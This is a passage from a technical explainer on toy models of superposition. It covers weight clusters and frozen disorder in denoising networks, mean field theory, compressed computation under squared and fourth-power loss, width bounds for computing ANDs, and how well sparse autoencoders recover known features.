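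where $w_{jk}$ is the encoder weight from feature $j$ to neuron $k$, and $v_{ik}$ is the decoder weight from neuron $k$ to output $i$. There are no biases. Unlike the standard model, this network has its nonlinearity in the hidden layer and uses separate weights for writing and reading. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains why these two choices go together. If the hidden layer is linear and the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, the transposed encoder is close to the best decoder, so one matrix can do both jobs. A nonlinearity in the hidden layer removes that justification.

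The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is almost equal to its input near zero. Cubing it makes it nearly flat there. A neuron whose weighted sum is 0.1 outputs about 0.001, while one whose sum is 1.5 outputs 0.74. A 15-fold difference in the sum thus becomes a difference of about 750-fold in the output, so a neuron can suppress weak noise without a bias. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also used an odd power and no biases, but they applied the power to the output. Vaintrob chose the cubed tanh mainly because the theory is simpler when the function is odd (changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output), bounded and flat at zero.

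The loss also had to change, because plain squared error rewards a useless solution. Suppose a network reconstructs both active features perfectly but is off by 0.03 on each of its other 3,070 outputs. Its total squared error is about 2.8. A network that outputs zero for everything loses all the information, yet its error is only 2.

The researchers rebalanced the loss to discourage this. One way is to average the squared error separately over the active outputs and over the inactive outputs, then add the two averages. The all-zero network would then have a loss of 1, and the useful network a loss of 0.0009.

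### Clusters with and without superposition

The main run had $n = 3{,}072$ features and $m = 1{,}024$ neurons. The control had more neurons than features but the same number of weights as the main run. Each network's scatter plot has about three million dots, one for each encoder weight $w_{ik}$ plotted against the matching decoder weight $v_{ik}$.

Early in training, the encoder weights separate into clusters. In a smaller model whose weights were plotted during training, most were close to 0 and the others were close to 1.5 or −1.5. A weight near zero has almost no effect, so the clusters show which features each neuron responds to.

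The weights formed clusters in both fully trained networks. In the control, they took just five values, apart from tiny numerical errors. In the network with superposition, each cluster was spread out, and the positions of the weights inside it looked random.

The control has enough neurons for each one to handle at most one feature, so a weight's value depends only on how many neurons its feature has. If some features had one neuron and others had two, for example, the weights would take five values: a positive and a negative value for each case, plus zero.

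Input noise alone can't explain the clouds, since the control had it too. A small training sample can't explain them either, because the training data was effectively unlimited.

### Frustration and frozen disorder

The explanation uses frustration, an idea from the physics of magnets. *Spin Glasses* (Tahriri, Mahdikhah and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the inability to satisfy all of a magnet's interactions at the same time. The simplest example has three spins, tiny magnets that point either up or down. Each pair has lower energy when its spins point in opposite directions. If the first spin points up and the second down, the third has to match one of them.

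The three spins have eight possible arrangements. In two of them all three spins point the same way, so no pair is satisfied. Each of the other six leaves one pair unsatisfied, so the triangle has six lowest-energy states. Four such spins in a square can alternate up and down without conflict, and they have only two lowest-energy states. When many triangles join into a large lattice, the number of lowest-energy states becomes enormous, and most of them show no regular pattern.

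In the denoising network, the loss corresponds to the energy, and the pattern of zero, positive and negative weights corresponds to the spins. Two features interfere less if they use different neurons, but with 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons, some pairs must share neurons.

The comparison with spins is not exact, because the signs carry little information. Since $\phi$ is odd, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a neuron leaves the network's output unchanged. In the researchers' fuller description, all the nonzero encoder weights of any one neuron have the same sign. The important irregularity is therefore in which features connect to which neurons.

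This also differs from the antipodal pairs in the standard model, which depend on an output ReLU to remove negative interference. The denoising network has no output ReLU.

A theoretical calculation suggested that, for suitable numbers of features and neurons, a random pattern is about as good as any other. In such a pattern, each feature connects to each neuron independently with a fixed probability $q$, and each neuron is then given a sign. This random description fitted trained networks well, both in the structure of their connections and in the loss they reached. The researchers still expected the best patterns to have some hidden structure that makes them slightly better than random ones.

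In physics, quenched, or frozen, disorder is irregularity that stays fixed while other parts of a system adjust to it. Tahriri and colleagues give the example of a copper-manganese alloy, in which the manganese atoms take random positions when the alloy forms and stay there. The denoising network's pattern formed during training on a task that treats all features alike, and nobody imposed a random pattern on it. Magnets may have a counterpart to this, since Tahriri and colleagues mention lattices whose geometry could produce glassy behaviour without random impurities.

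### How the pattern moves individual weights

A frozen pattern determines which cluster each weight belongs to. It also affects the weight's exact value. Suppose a weight moves a small distance $\delta$ from the centre of its cluster while the others stay where they are. The loss is then approximately

$$L(\delta)\approx L_0+g\,\delta+\tfrac12 h\,\delta^2,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss at the centre and $h$ is its curvature. The loss is lowest at $\delta=-g/h$.

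In the control, $g$ is the same for all weights with the same role, so they move by the same amount and the cluster stays sharp. With superposition, $g$ depends on which other features use the same neuron and on where else those features overlap.

If $q$ were 0.01, a neuron would respond to about 31 of the 3,072 features on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5. Some neurons would respond to about 20 features and others to more than 40. A weight into a neuron that responds to more features is subject to more interference, so its best value is different.

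Each slope is the sum of many small, roughly independent contributions from different features, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian. The theory therefore predicts that, in large enough networks, the weights will form a Gaussian cloud around each cluster centre. Physicists sometimes call this kind of fixed random influence a pinning field.

Moving all the weights together turns $g$ into a vector and $h$ into a matrix, but the argument is the same. In this network, each pattern usually had only one minimum near it, so the pattern almost completely determined the small shifts.

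### Mean field theory

The predictions about patterns and clouds come from mean field theory, a method for describing systems with a great many interacting parts. It treats each part as responding to a background made up of all the others, rather than following every interaction. Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan explain in *Mean field sequence* that, in a neural network, the background determines the statistical distribution of each neuron's weights, and the neurons together produce the background. A solution is a distribution of weights that produces a background which gives back the same distribution.

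Vaintrob and Greenspan demonstrated this with a network that takes two numbers as input. After training it, they kept its combined output fixed as the background and trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each independently. Plotted together, the new neurons' weights formed the same cloverleaf shape as the original ones, and the network built from them had a similar loss. When they used an unsuitable background, the shapes did not match.

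Vaintrob and Greenspan say the denoising network fits a small extension of this theory. A known weakness of the simplest version, according to *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), is that it draws all neurons from the same distribution and pushes them to align in the same average way. In one test, the correct answer depended on only four of 35 inputs. Plain mean field theory predicted that the weights from those four inputs would stand out, but far less than they did in networks sampled by a method that keeps the interactions between neurons. A modified version of the theory corrected most of this error. Similar interactions could affect the shape of the clouds in the denoising network, though the test did not cover that case.

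### How well the explanation holds up

The main prediction that failed was that the clouds would be Gaussian. In the run with 3,072 features, the central cloud looked roughly Gaussian, but each of the two outer clouds seemed to contain two types of point. Vaintrob suggested that the simple theory misses some structure, and that the network is at the small end of the range where the theory should apply. Larger runs could distinguish these explanations, because if size is the problem, the outer clouds should become more Gaussian as the number of neurons grows.

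The results were also less regular with the more ordinary choices of GELU as the activation function and a softmax loss, which turns the outputs into probabilities. The weights still formed clouds, but a weight in one small cloud was tied to weights in a larger one, so a theory that treats each pair of weights separately no longer applies. Irregular signs also appeared. In another run with 768 features and 512 neurons, close to the boundary of superposition, the weights had an intricate regular structure that the researchers could not model.

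The control is useful but imperfect, because it keeps the number of weights equal by changing both the number of features and the number of neurons. A cleaner experiment would keep the features the same and widen the hidden layer in steps, to test whether the clouds sharpen as the number of neurons passes the number of features.

Disorder must depend on having very many arrangements with almost the same loss, as well as on frustration. Five features in a plane are frustrated, in the sense that their directions can't all be perpendicular, yet the 2022 models arranged them in a regular pentagon. Having so many nearly equal arrangements seems more likely in wide layers, where Guo and colleagues could also treat overlaps as random.

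Having more features than dimensions does not automatically produce clouds of weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a one-layer ReLU network to detect when any two of its on-off inputs are active together. The network stored the many possible pairs in superposition, but the weights in that layer took only two values.

#### What happens when the clouds are removed

Another 2026 experiment allows a more direct check of how much the small scale matters. The researchers trained a network with 100 sparse inputs and 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of every input, using the fourth power of the error as the loss. The encoder weights again formed clusters. Each feature had large positive weights to a handful of neurons, usually five to seven, and small negative weights to the rest.

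The researchers then removed the variation within the clusters by giving all the large encoder weights one value and all the small ones another. They also replaced the decoder with a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder. The loss rose by 13%. The pattern of large and small weights therefore accounts for most of what this network does, and the finer detail in the weights improves its performance modestly.

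The choice of pattern mattered more. With a simple random pattern in place of the trained one, the loss was 90% above that of the original network. With a designed pattern, in which every neuron served the same number of features and the overlaps were small, it was only 12% above. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost any random pattern is about equally good. However, the idea could still hold for wide denoising networks, since this network had only 50 neurons and a different task, activation function and loss.

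The same experiment partly supports the crowding explanation. The large weights tended to be smaller on neurons shared by more features, and this accounted for most of the variation among those weights. But when the starting pattern made every neuron equally crowded, the best individual weights still varied about as much. Something else must therefore contribute, perhaps how each feature's overlaps are spread over its neurons.

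*The Persian Rug* (2024) describes a toy model whose learned algorithm is insensitive to the fine details of its weights, so researchers would gain little from explaining each weight. The 13% increase suggests that the network with 50 neurons is partly sensitive to these details. To find out how sensitive the denoising network is, one could replace each weight with the centre of its cluster and measure the change in loss.

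### Importance that depends on other features

In the denoising experiment, all features matter equally, although a rebalanced loss can weight an error by whether the feature itself is active. The weight could also depend on *other* features. For example, a dog's breed may matter in a photograph of a pet but not in one of traffic, where the make of a car matters more. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, a companion to *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, tests whether features that are never important at the same time are more likely to be in superposition together.

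Interference between two such features can run in either direction, and the loss adds up the errors on each feature separately. It seems natural to expect this result if one assumes that interference always falls on the feature that doesn't matter at that moment.

This example uses two independent on-off features with $p = 0.05$, one hidden dimension and zero biases, as in the first two-feature example. The model can store both features in opposite directions or drop one. The table gives the expected loss under four rules for when an error on a feature counts.

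| When an error on a feature counts | Both stored in opposite directions | One feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Always, with importance 1/2 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| A coin toss picks one feature, with importance 1 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| Only when the other feature is off | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Only when the other feature is on | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

The first two rows are identical. With the coin toss, the features are never important together, but each has an average importance of 1/2, and the expected loss depends only on that average. The same is true for any number of features, provided that whatever decides the importance is independent of the errors. Features that are never important together then have no special reason to share a dimension.

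The last two rows differ because one feature's importance depends directly on the other. If an error counts only when the other feature is off, storing the two features in opposite directions works perfectly, since it fails only when both are on. If an error counts only when the other feature is on, opposite directions fail in exactly the cases that count, and dropping a feature gives a lower loss.

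The effect resembles correlation but differs from it. Under the third rule, storing both features in the *same* direction, with $W=[1,1]$, also gives a loss of zero. When only feature 1 is on, the output wrongly shows feature 2 as on too, but errors on feature 2 do not count while feature 1 is on. For ordinary anticorrelated features, this error would add to the loss. Under the fourth rule, the same directions with both biases set to −1 give a loss of zero, because each output is 1 only when both features are on.

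In a larger model, one can look for these effects in the matrix $W^TW$ by checking whether overlaps are more common between features that are never important together. If the layer also stores the feature that controls importance, that feature may interfere with the others just when their importance changes, making the errors depend on it.

### Designing an experiment with more than two scales

Vaintrob proposed creating more than two scales by varying the importance, size or noise of features, or by correlating them. A few trial runs with different types of feature had not produced a setting that worked well in both experiment and theory. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, including Vaintrob and Teixeira, have since set out a broader research programme on scales in neural networks in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026). Greenspan has also described a team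 at Principles of Intelligence that builds synthetic data sets with known structure to test theories and interpretability tools.

A new type of feature does not necessarily add a scale. The denoising network has separate weights for writing and reading, so it can compensate for differences in feature magnitude by rescaling those weights. If half the features had the value 3 instead of 1, their encoder weights could cluster near 0.5 instead of 1.5, but multiplying each weight by its feature's value would remove the extra clusters. An experiment can therefore keep all values at 1 and vary noise and importance instead.

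#### An illustrative grid

The grid below illustrates such a design, with numbers chosen to be practical. It uses the denoising task with 3,072 features in 384 groups of eight. Each input has exactly two active features. The first is chosen at random, and the second comes from the same group with a probability the experimenter sets.

| Setting | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 |
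| Probability that the second feature is from the same group | 0.2% (chance), 50%, 90% |
| Standard deviation of the noise on half the features | 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 |

The other half of the features always have noise of 0.02. The combinations make 36 settings, and training five networks from different random starting weights for each gives 180 runs. The widest network has more neurons than features, so it acts as a control with the same data.

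Several things have to stay fixed. Each feature should be active equally often in every setting, on about 0.065% of inputs, which this design ensures by making all groups the same size. Each group should contain four features of each noise type, so that the effect of noise is separate from the effect of group membership. The activation function, the loss and the supply of fresh data should also stay the same. The number of weights changes with the width, so training should continue until the loss levels off in every network.

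#### What to measure

The first measurement is how many neurons two features share in each network, compared between pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups. The baseline is a random pattern of connections with the same number per feature and per neuron. Strong correlation might lead features in a group to share neurons or to avoid sharing them, and either would add structure at a scale between single features and the whole layer.

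The second is the position of each weight relative to the centre of its cluster. This position may vary with the feature's noise level, its group and how crowded the neuron is, with some variation left unexplained. Suppose the clusters are 1.5 apart, the average weights of quiet and noisy features differ by 0.2, and the remaining spread is 0.03. These sizes are different enough to count as three scales. If the averages differed by only 0.04, that difference would be hard to tell from the remaining spread, and calling it a separate scale would add little.

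Researchers can test whether the scales affect what the network does by removing them one at a time, starting with the smallest. Replacing each weight with the average for its cluster and noise type removes the smallest scale, and replacing it with the centre of its cluster removes the next smallest as well. The increase in loss at each step measures how much the network relies on that scale.

The full grid is necessary because the settings may interact. Extra noise might shift the weights by 0.1 when features are independent and by 0.3 when groups are strongly correlated, and an experiment that changed only one setting at a time would miss this difference. To test how noise causes the shift, one could keep the pattern of connections from a trained network, change the noise, and retrain only the sizes of the nonzero weights. If the weights shift as much as they do when the network is trained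 from scratch, the noise acts directly on the small scale. If they shift much less, most of the effect comes from a change in the pattern.

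## Computing with features in superposition

The denoising network came from a theory of how networks compute with superposed features, but it only removes noise from the features it receives. Most layers of a real network also have to produce new features. For example, the car detector in InceptionV1 combines wheel and window features to detect cars.

In the standard model, the hidden layer only carries values from the input to the output. The model has fewer hidden dimensions than features, but it applies a separate ReLU to the output for each of the $n$ features. A layer that computes in superposition has to compute more than $m$ nonlinear functions with only $m$ hidden neurons. Each neuron applies its ReLU to a sum over several features, so interference passes through the nonlinearity along with the signal.

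Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a ReLU in its hidden layer to reproduce ten features with five neurons. When the features were very rare, each one used its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. But this setup was not enough to study computation in superposition, because copying an input does not require a hidden ReLU, and the model bypassed it where possible. When it had hidden biases, it learned positive ones, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. The researchers therefore chose a target that the network could not compute without its hidden nonlinearity.

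### The absolute-value network

The target was the absolute value of each feature, with active values uniform between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute it exactly:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The network has separate weights for reading and writing, and a second ReLU on the output:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h + b).$$

With three features and six neurons, training produced the exact solution, which uses one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side.

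Elhage and colleagues then used $n = 100$ features, $m = 40$ neurons and importances $I_i = 0.8^i$. Without sharing, 40 neurons can serve only 20 features. At $p = 1$ and $p = 0.3$, every neuron responded to a single feature. A few slightly polysemantic neurons appeared at $p = 0.1$. At $p = 0.03$, a small group of neurons represented many features of low importance, while the neurons for the most important features still responded to one feature each. By $p = 0.001$, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The storage phase diagrams show a similar change, but here it is visible in individual neurons.

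Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, and its weaker ones come from a mixture of features.

#### The asymmetric motif

In a model where features shared few neurons, Elhage and colleagues traced how two features used the same neuron. The neuron computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - \tfrac12x_2)$, then adds $h/2$ to the first output and $2h$ to the second. It handles positive values of feature 1 and negative values of feature 2.

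| Input | $h$ | Added to output 1 | Correct | Added to output 2 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1,\ x_2 = 0$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 0,\ x_2 = -1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each feature produces the right value on its own output. With the more obvious weights, $[1, -1]$ for reading and $[1, 1]$ for writing, each feature would also add 1 to the other's output. The asymmetric weights reduce one of these errors to 1/4 and raise the other to 4.

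A second neuron corrects the large error by strongly inhibiting output 2 when $x_1$ is positive. If it contributes $-5x_1$, for example, the total for output 2 in the first row is −1, which the output ReLU turns into the correct value of 0. In the second row this neuron is inactive, so output 2 is still correct. The arrangement fails when both features are active, which is rare when features are sparse. For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the outputs are 1.25 and 0 instead of 1 and 1.

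The motif needs an extra neuron for inhibition. Two dedicated neurons could handle these two sides separately without error, so the motif saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron also has another use. Elhage and colleagues also left a few weights unexplained, though they believe these act as small conditional biases.

### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for splitting weights into components on a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. The network has 50 ReLU neurons and takes 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. The target for each feature $x_i$ is $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$.

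The model first embeds the features in a 1,000-dimensional space, giving each one a fixed random direction. The neurons read from this space and write back to it, and a residual connection carries the input past them unchanged. The final readout uses the same random directions. In principle, then, the residual connection supplies $x_i$ and the neurons need to supply only $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$.

The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the rest. The average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2$ over the interval from −1 to 1 is 1/6, so this baseline has an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, per feature (after dividing by the activation probability). The trained network did better, which suggested that it was computing in superposition. Braun and colleagues suspected, however, that the solution might depend less on sparsity than superposition should, so they called the phenomenon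 *compressed computation* instead.

#### The hidden mixing term

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random directions. Let $E$ be the matrix with these directions as columns. The residual connection delivers $E^TEx$ rather than $x$, because the directions are not exactly perpendicular. To reach the target, the neurons have to make up the difference, so their real task is

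$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - E^TE.$$

The matrix $M$ mixes a little of every other feature into each target. Its off-diagonal entries are dot products between random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, so their typical size is about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03.

Bhagat and colleagues trained the 50 neurons directly on this target and reproduced the original results. When they set $M$ to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. To test whether mixing had helped training find a solution that would also work without it, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on unmixed targets. Its loss immediately returned to the baseline. They also drew $M$ at random with standard deviations from 0 to 0.08, and the loss was lowest near 0.03. Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs with no error bars.

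A short calculation supports the result at $M = 0$. Suppose only feature $j$ is active, with a positive value $v$. The network has no biases, so its output is $v$ times a fixed vector $c_j$. The 100 vectors $c_j$ form a matrix $C$ of rank at most 50, because everything passes through 50 neurons. A perfect network would have $C = I$. By the standard theorem on low-rank approximation, the squared differences between the entries of $C$ and $I$ add up to at least $100 - 50 = 50$. Computing half the features perfectly reaches this limit, so no choice of weights can have a lower squared error on inputs with one active feature.

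The absolute-value network was also trained on squared error, but this limit doesn't apply to it. Its output ReLU can remove negative interference, unlike the linear output of the compressed-computation network.

Mixing changes the limit because the target matrix for positive values becomes $I + M$, which is larger in some directions than in others, and the network can give up the 50 directions in which the matrix is smallest. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the trained neurons read and wrote mostly within the space of the top 50 singular vectors of $I + M$. But for negative values the neurons now have to produce $Mx$ instead of zero, and $Mx$ grows with $M$, which may be why the advantage peaked and then shrank.

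Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the complete mechanism. Weights they built from a factorization of $M$ also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained network did.

### Changing how errors count

The rank limit applies to squared error. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used $L^4$ loss instead. They also removed the residual connection, making the target exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, and kept 100 features and 50 neurons. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so an average of two were active per input.

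Under squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. To measure this, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the error across features by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the others have equal errors. They measured 0.999. When they trained with the error raised to the power 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 instead, the ratio fell to between 0.028 and 0.046, so the error was almost equal across all 100 features. The ratio varied by at most 0.003 across random seeds.

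#### Why squared error is the borderline

The same rank argument explains why the exponent matters so much. Suppose that a network treats all features equally and returns a fraction $g$ of each active value. Since its rank is at most 50, the squared interference from one active feature of value 1 must add up to at least $g^2$ on average. If the interference spreads evenly over the other 99 outputs, the total error with exponent $q$ is

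$$(1-g)^q + 99\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{99}}\right)^q.$$

For $q = 2$ this is $(1-g)^2 + g^2$, which has a minimum of 1/2 at $g = 1/2$. Giving half the features their own neurons and ignoring the rest also has an average error of 1/2, because the error is 0 for half of them and 1 for the others. Sharing neurons can therefore only tie at best, and separate neurons can then do better on inputs with several active features.

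For $q = 4$, the minimum loss is about 0.006, while handling only half the features still gives a loss of 1/2. Even at $q = 2.5$, sharing gives a loss of only 0.18. A higher exponent penalizes one large error much more than many small ones, and sharing replaces the large errors on ignored features with small errors on all outputs.

The minimum for $q = 4$ is at $g \approx 0.82$. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim activated one feature at a time in the trained network, its output followed a ReLU with a mean slope of about 0.81. They attribute the reduced slope to interference, since a smaller output for the active feature also means less leakage into the inactive ones.

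Computing all 100 functions approximately is therefore better only if the loss penalizes large errors more heavily than squared error does. The network's fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that handled only half the features. But because its mean slope was 0.81, its squared error on inputs with one positive feature must be at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the other network.

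*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports the same contrast in a separate study of 400 small networks. It compares the interference left by the best linear readout with the minimum possible for the same numbers of features and neurons. The interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum in networks trained on squared error, and 1.0002 times the minimum in networks trained on the fourth power of the error. The ratio is 1 when the best linear readout recovers all features equally well. Random directions also come close to the minimum, so a low ratio is not evidence of an unusually good arrangement of features.

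#### Testing the code

The fourth-power network is the one whose weights formed two clusters in the previous section. Each feature has large weights to five to seven neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When only one feature is active and its value is positive, only the neurons in its codeword respond, because the ReLU sets the others to zero.

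If the codeword identifies the feature, moving an activation pattern to another feature's codeword should change which output is largest. The researchers took the hidden values produced by one feature and placed them on the neurons of another feature with a codeword of the same length. In every pair they tried, the largest output switched to the second feature. The choice of neurons therefore determines which of the decoder's outputs is largest, whatever the exact hidden values. The researchers checked only the largest output, so the test does not show that the other outputs stay small.

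They also replaced the decoder alone with a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, which it already closely matched. This raised the loss by 15%. When they trained with this constraint from the start, the loss was only 5% higher, so most of the 15% arose because the encoder had adapted to a slightly different decoder.

Embedding the features in 1,000 random dimensions, as in the original model, gave the same solution. A network ten times larger, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, also spread its errors evenly, but the researchers did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

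### How much width computation needs

These experiments have fixed sizes, while theoretical work studies how the required width grows with the number of features. The usual test function is AND, which is 1 only if two on-off features are both on. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ANDs that each have their own output unit and read from the same superposed layer. The features have random directions, and $k$ of them are active. If $k$ is small enough for $\log k$ to be negligible beside $\log n$, a width of about $8k\ln n$ makes all the ANDs correct with high probability, using a threshold halfway between one and two active features. Making the *average number* of errors vanish takes twice that width, because the ANDs share the same readings, and a rare bad reading can cause enough errors at once to raise the average. With the best threshold, both widths fall to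 a quarter of these values.

A computation can also be spread across many neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of −1, so it responds only when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives an estimate of that pair's AND. For a fixed number of active features, they prove that a single layer can make all $n(n-1)/2$ ANDs readable to any chosen accuracy. The required width grows only as a power of $\log n$, or roughly as $\sqrt n$ if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound for architectures that can compute any list of $N$ ANDs, given suitable weights. Such an architecture needs at least about $\sqrt{N\log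 N}$ neurons if its depth and numerical precision are fixed, although storing the $N$ results takes only about $\log N$ dimensions. Their own construction uses about $\sqrt N\log N$ neurons, which is close to the bound. As Shi and colleagues explain, the two results are compatible because the network for all pairs computes one fixed function, while the lower bound comes from the number of weights needed to specify an arbitrary list.

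In both constructions the researchers choose the weights, and the proofs don't establish whether gradient descent would find them. The guarantees can also require enormous networks, since one of the bounds contains $(\log_2 n)^8$, which is about 25 billion for a million features. Hänni and colleagues prove that *random* weights make all the ANDs readable if the layer is wide enough, so a successful probe for an AND is weak evidence that a trained network uses it. In *Compressed Computation*, networks trained on the all-pairs task learned a different solution from the construction. Most weights in the construction are zero, but every trained neuron responded to every input, with typical weights of 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. This happened even when there were enough neurons for each pair to have its own. Other trained networks came closer to the theory. The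 short codewords of the fourth-power network resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, and Adler and Shavit report that a later study found one of their routing patterns in small networks trained by gradient descent.

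## Recovering known features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study a language model have to infer its feature directions from its hidden vectors $h$. Sparse autoencoders are widely used for this, and researchers can measure how well they work by testing them on toy models, whose features are known.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce another network's hidden vectors. It resembles the standard toy model turned inside out. The toy model squeezes many features through a narrow layer, while the autoencoder expands the narrow vector into a wide layer of units, called latents, and then compresses it again:

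$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step, the encoder, computes how strongly each latent activates. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the learned direction $d_j$, which latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction. If training succeeds, each $d_j$ matches the direction of one feature, and latent $j$ is active exactly when that feature is.

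An autoencoder can copy $h$ perfectly without revealing anything about the features, for example by using two ReLU latents per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative values. Researchers therefore add a sparsity rule. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the latents' activations to the loss. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more than $k$ latents and others fewer. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, below which it outputs zero. L0 is the average number of active latents per input.

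Sparsity should favor the true features because each hidden vector is a sum of only a few feature directions. If three features are active, three latents with the right directions can rebuild $h$ exactly, while most other sets of directions would need more latents.

### The 2022 test

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested this idea in 2022 in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and added up a few of them for each sample, rather than training a toy model to produce the superposition. Some features were much more frequent than others, and the features were randomly correlated. Each active feature had a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The autoencoder used ReLU latents and an L1 penalty, and its learned directions had length 1.

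To measure success, they found the most similar learned direction for each true one and averaged the similarities:

$$\text{score} = \frac1n\sum_i \max_j\,\cos(w_i, d_j).$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Perfect recovery therefore scores 1, while 512 random directions would score about 0.19.

With a penalty from about 0.03 to 0.3, the autoencoder recovered almost all the true directions. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might find other directions that reconstructed the data just as well. Autoencoders with up to eight times as many latents as features also scored well, although larger ones needed larger penalties. When the penalty was too small, the reconstruction error was low but the directions were wrong.

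The score does not penalize learned directions that match no true feature, so an autoencoder with eight latents per feature could score 1 even if seven eighths of its latents were spurious. It also does not measure whether a latent is active on the same inputs as the feature it matches.

Nobody can compute this score for a language model, so the Conjecture researchers looked for signs of success that do not require knowing the true features. They suggested checking for latents that never activate, a range of penalties over which the reconstruction error barely changes, and agreement between autoencoders of different sizes. The last check assumes that there are many wrong sets of directions but only one right one. Other researchers soon reproduced the toy results. On a small language model, however, these signs differed so much from the toy case that the Conjecture team could not tell whether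 it had found the real features.

A commenter objected that all the features had the same scale, which there is no reason to expect in a real network. The researchers agreed and suggested varying the magnitudes in future data. A short calculation shows why scale matters with an L1 penalty. Suppose a latent already has the right direction and its feature has the value $x$. The activation that minimises $(x-a)^2+\lambda a$ is

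$$a = x - \lambda/2,$$

or zero if $x$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature at full strength comes back as 0.9, but a feature whose values never exceed 0.1 never activates its latent at all.

### Too few active latents

Sparsity rules can also go wrong when all the features have similar magnitudes. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed this with five features in 20 dimensions. The feature directions were perpendicular, so there was no superposition. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active at a time. Feature 1 had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the others, which were uncorrelated with one another.

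A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, but training moved away from it. The latents for features 2 to 5 each picked up a positive component of feature 1, but no component of one another's features. When the correlations were −0.4, they picked up a negative component of feature 1. With no correlation, the latents did not mix features, even at an L0 of 1.8.

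Stronger correlations and lower L0 both increased the mixing. When L0 was below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that negative correlations are common in language, so a latent for "French poetry" might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

They repeated the experiment with superposition by letting the five directions overlap slightly. An L0 of 1.8 now distorted the latents too much to analyse, so they used 1.9. The results were noisier, but the mixing still followed the sign of the correlation.

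#### When the wrong direction has the lower error

A two-feature example, adapted from the same work, shows why training moves away from the correct solution. Feature 1 is "dog" and feature 2 is "golden retriever", and their directions are perpendicular with length 1. Only "dog" is active on 40% of inputs, both features are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. Active features have the value 1. The autoencoder has two latents but can use only one per input, and its reconstruction is the projection of $h$ onto that latent's direction.

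| Direction of latent 1 | Direction of latent 2 | Error, "dog" only | Error, both | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| $(0.83, 0.55)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

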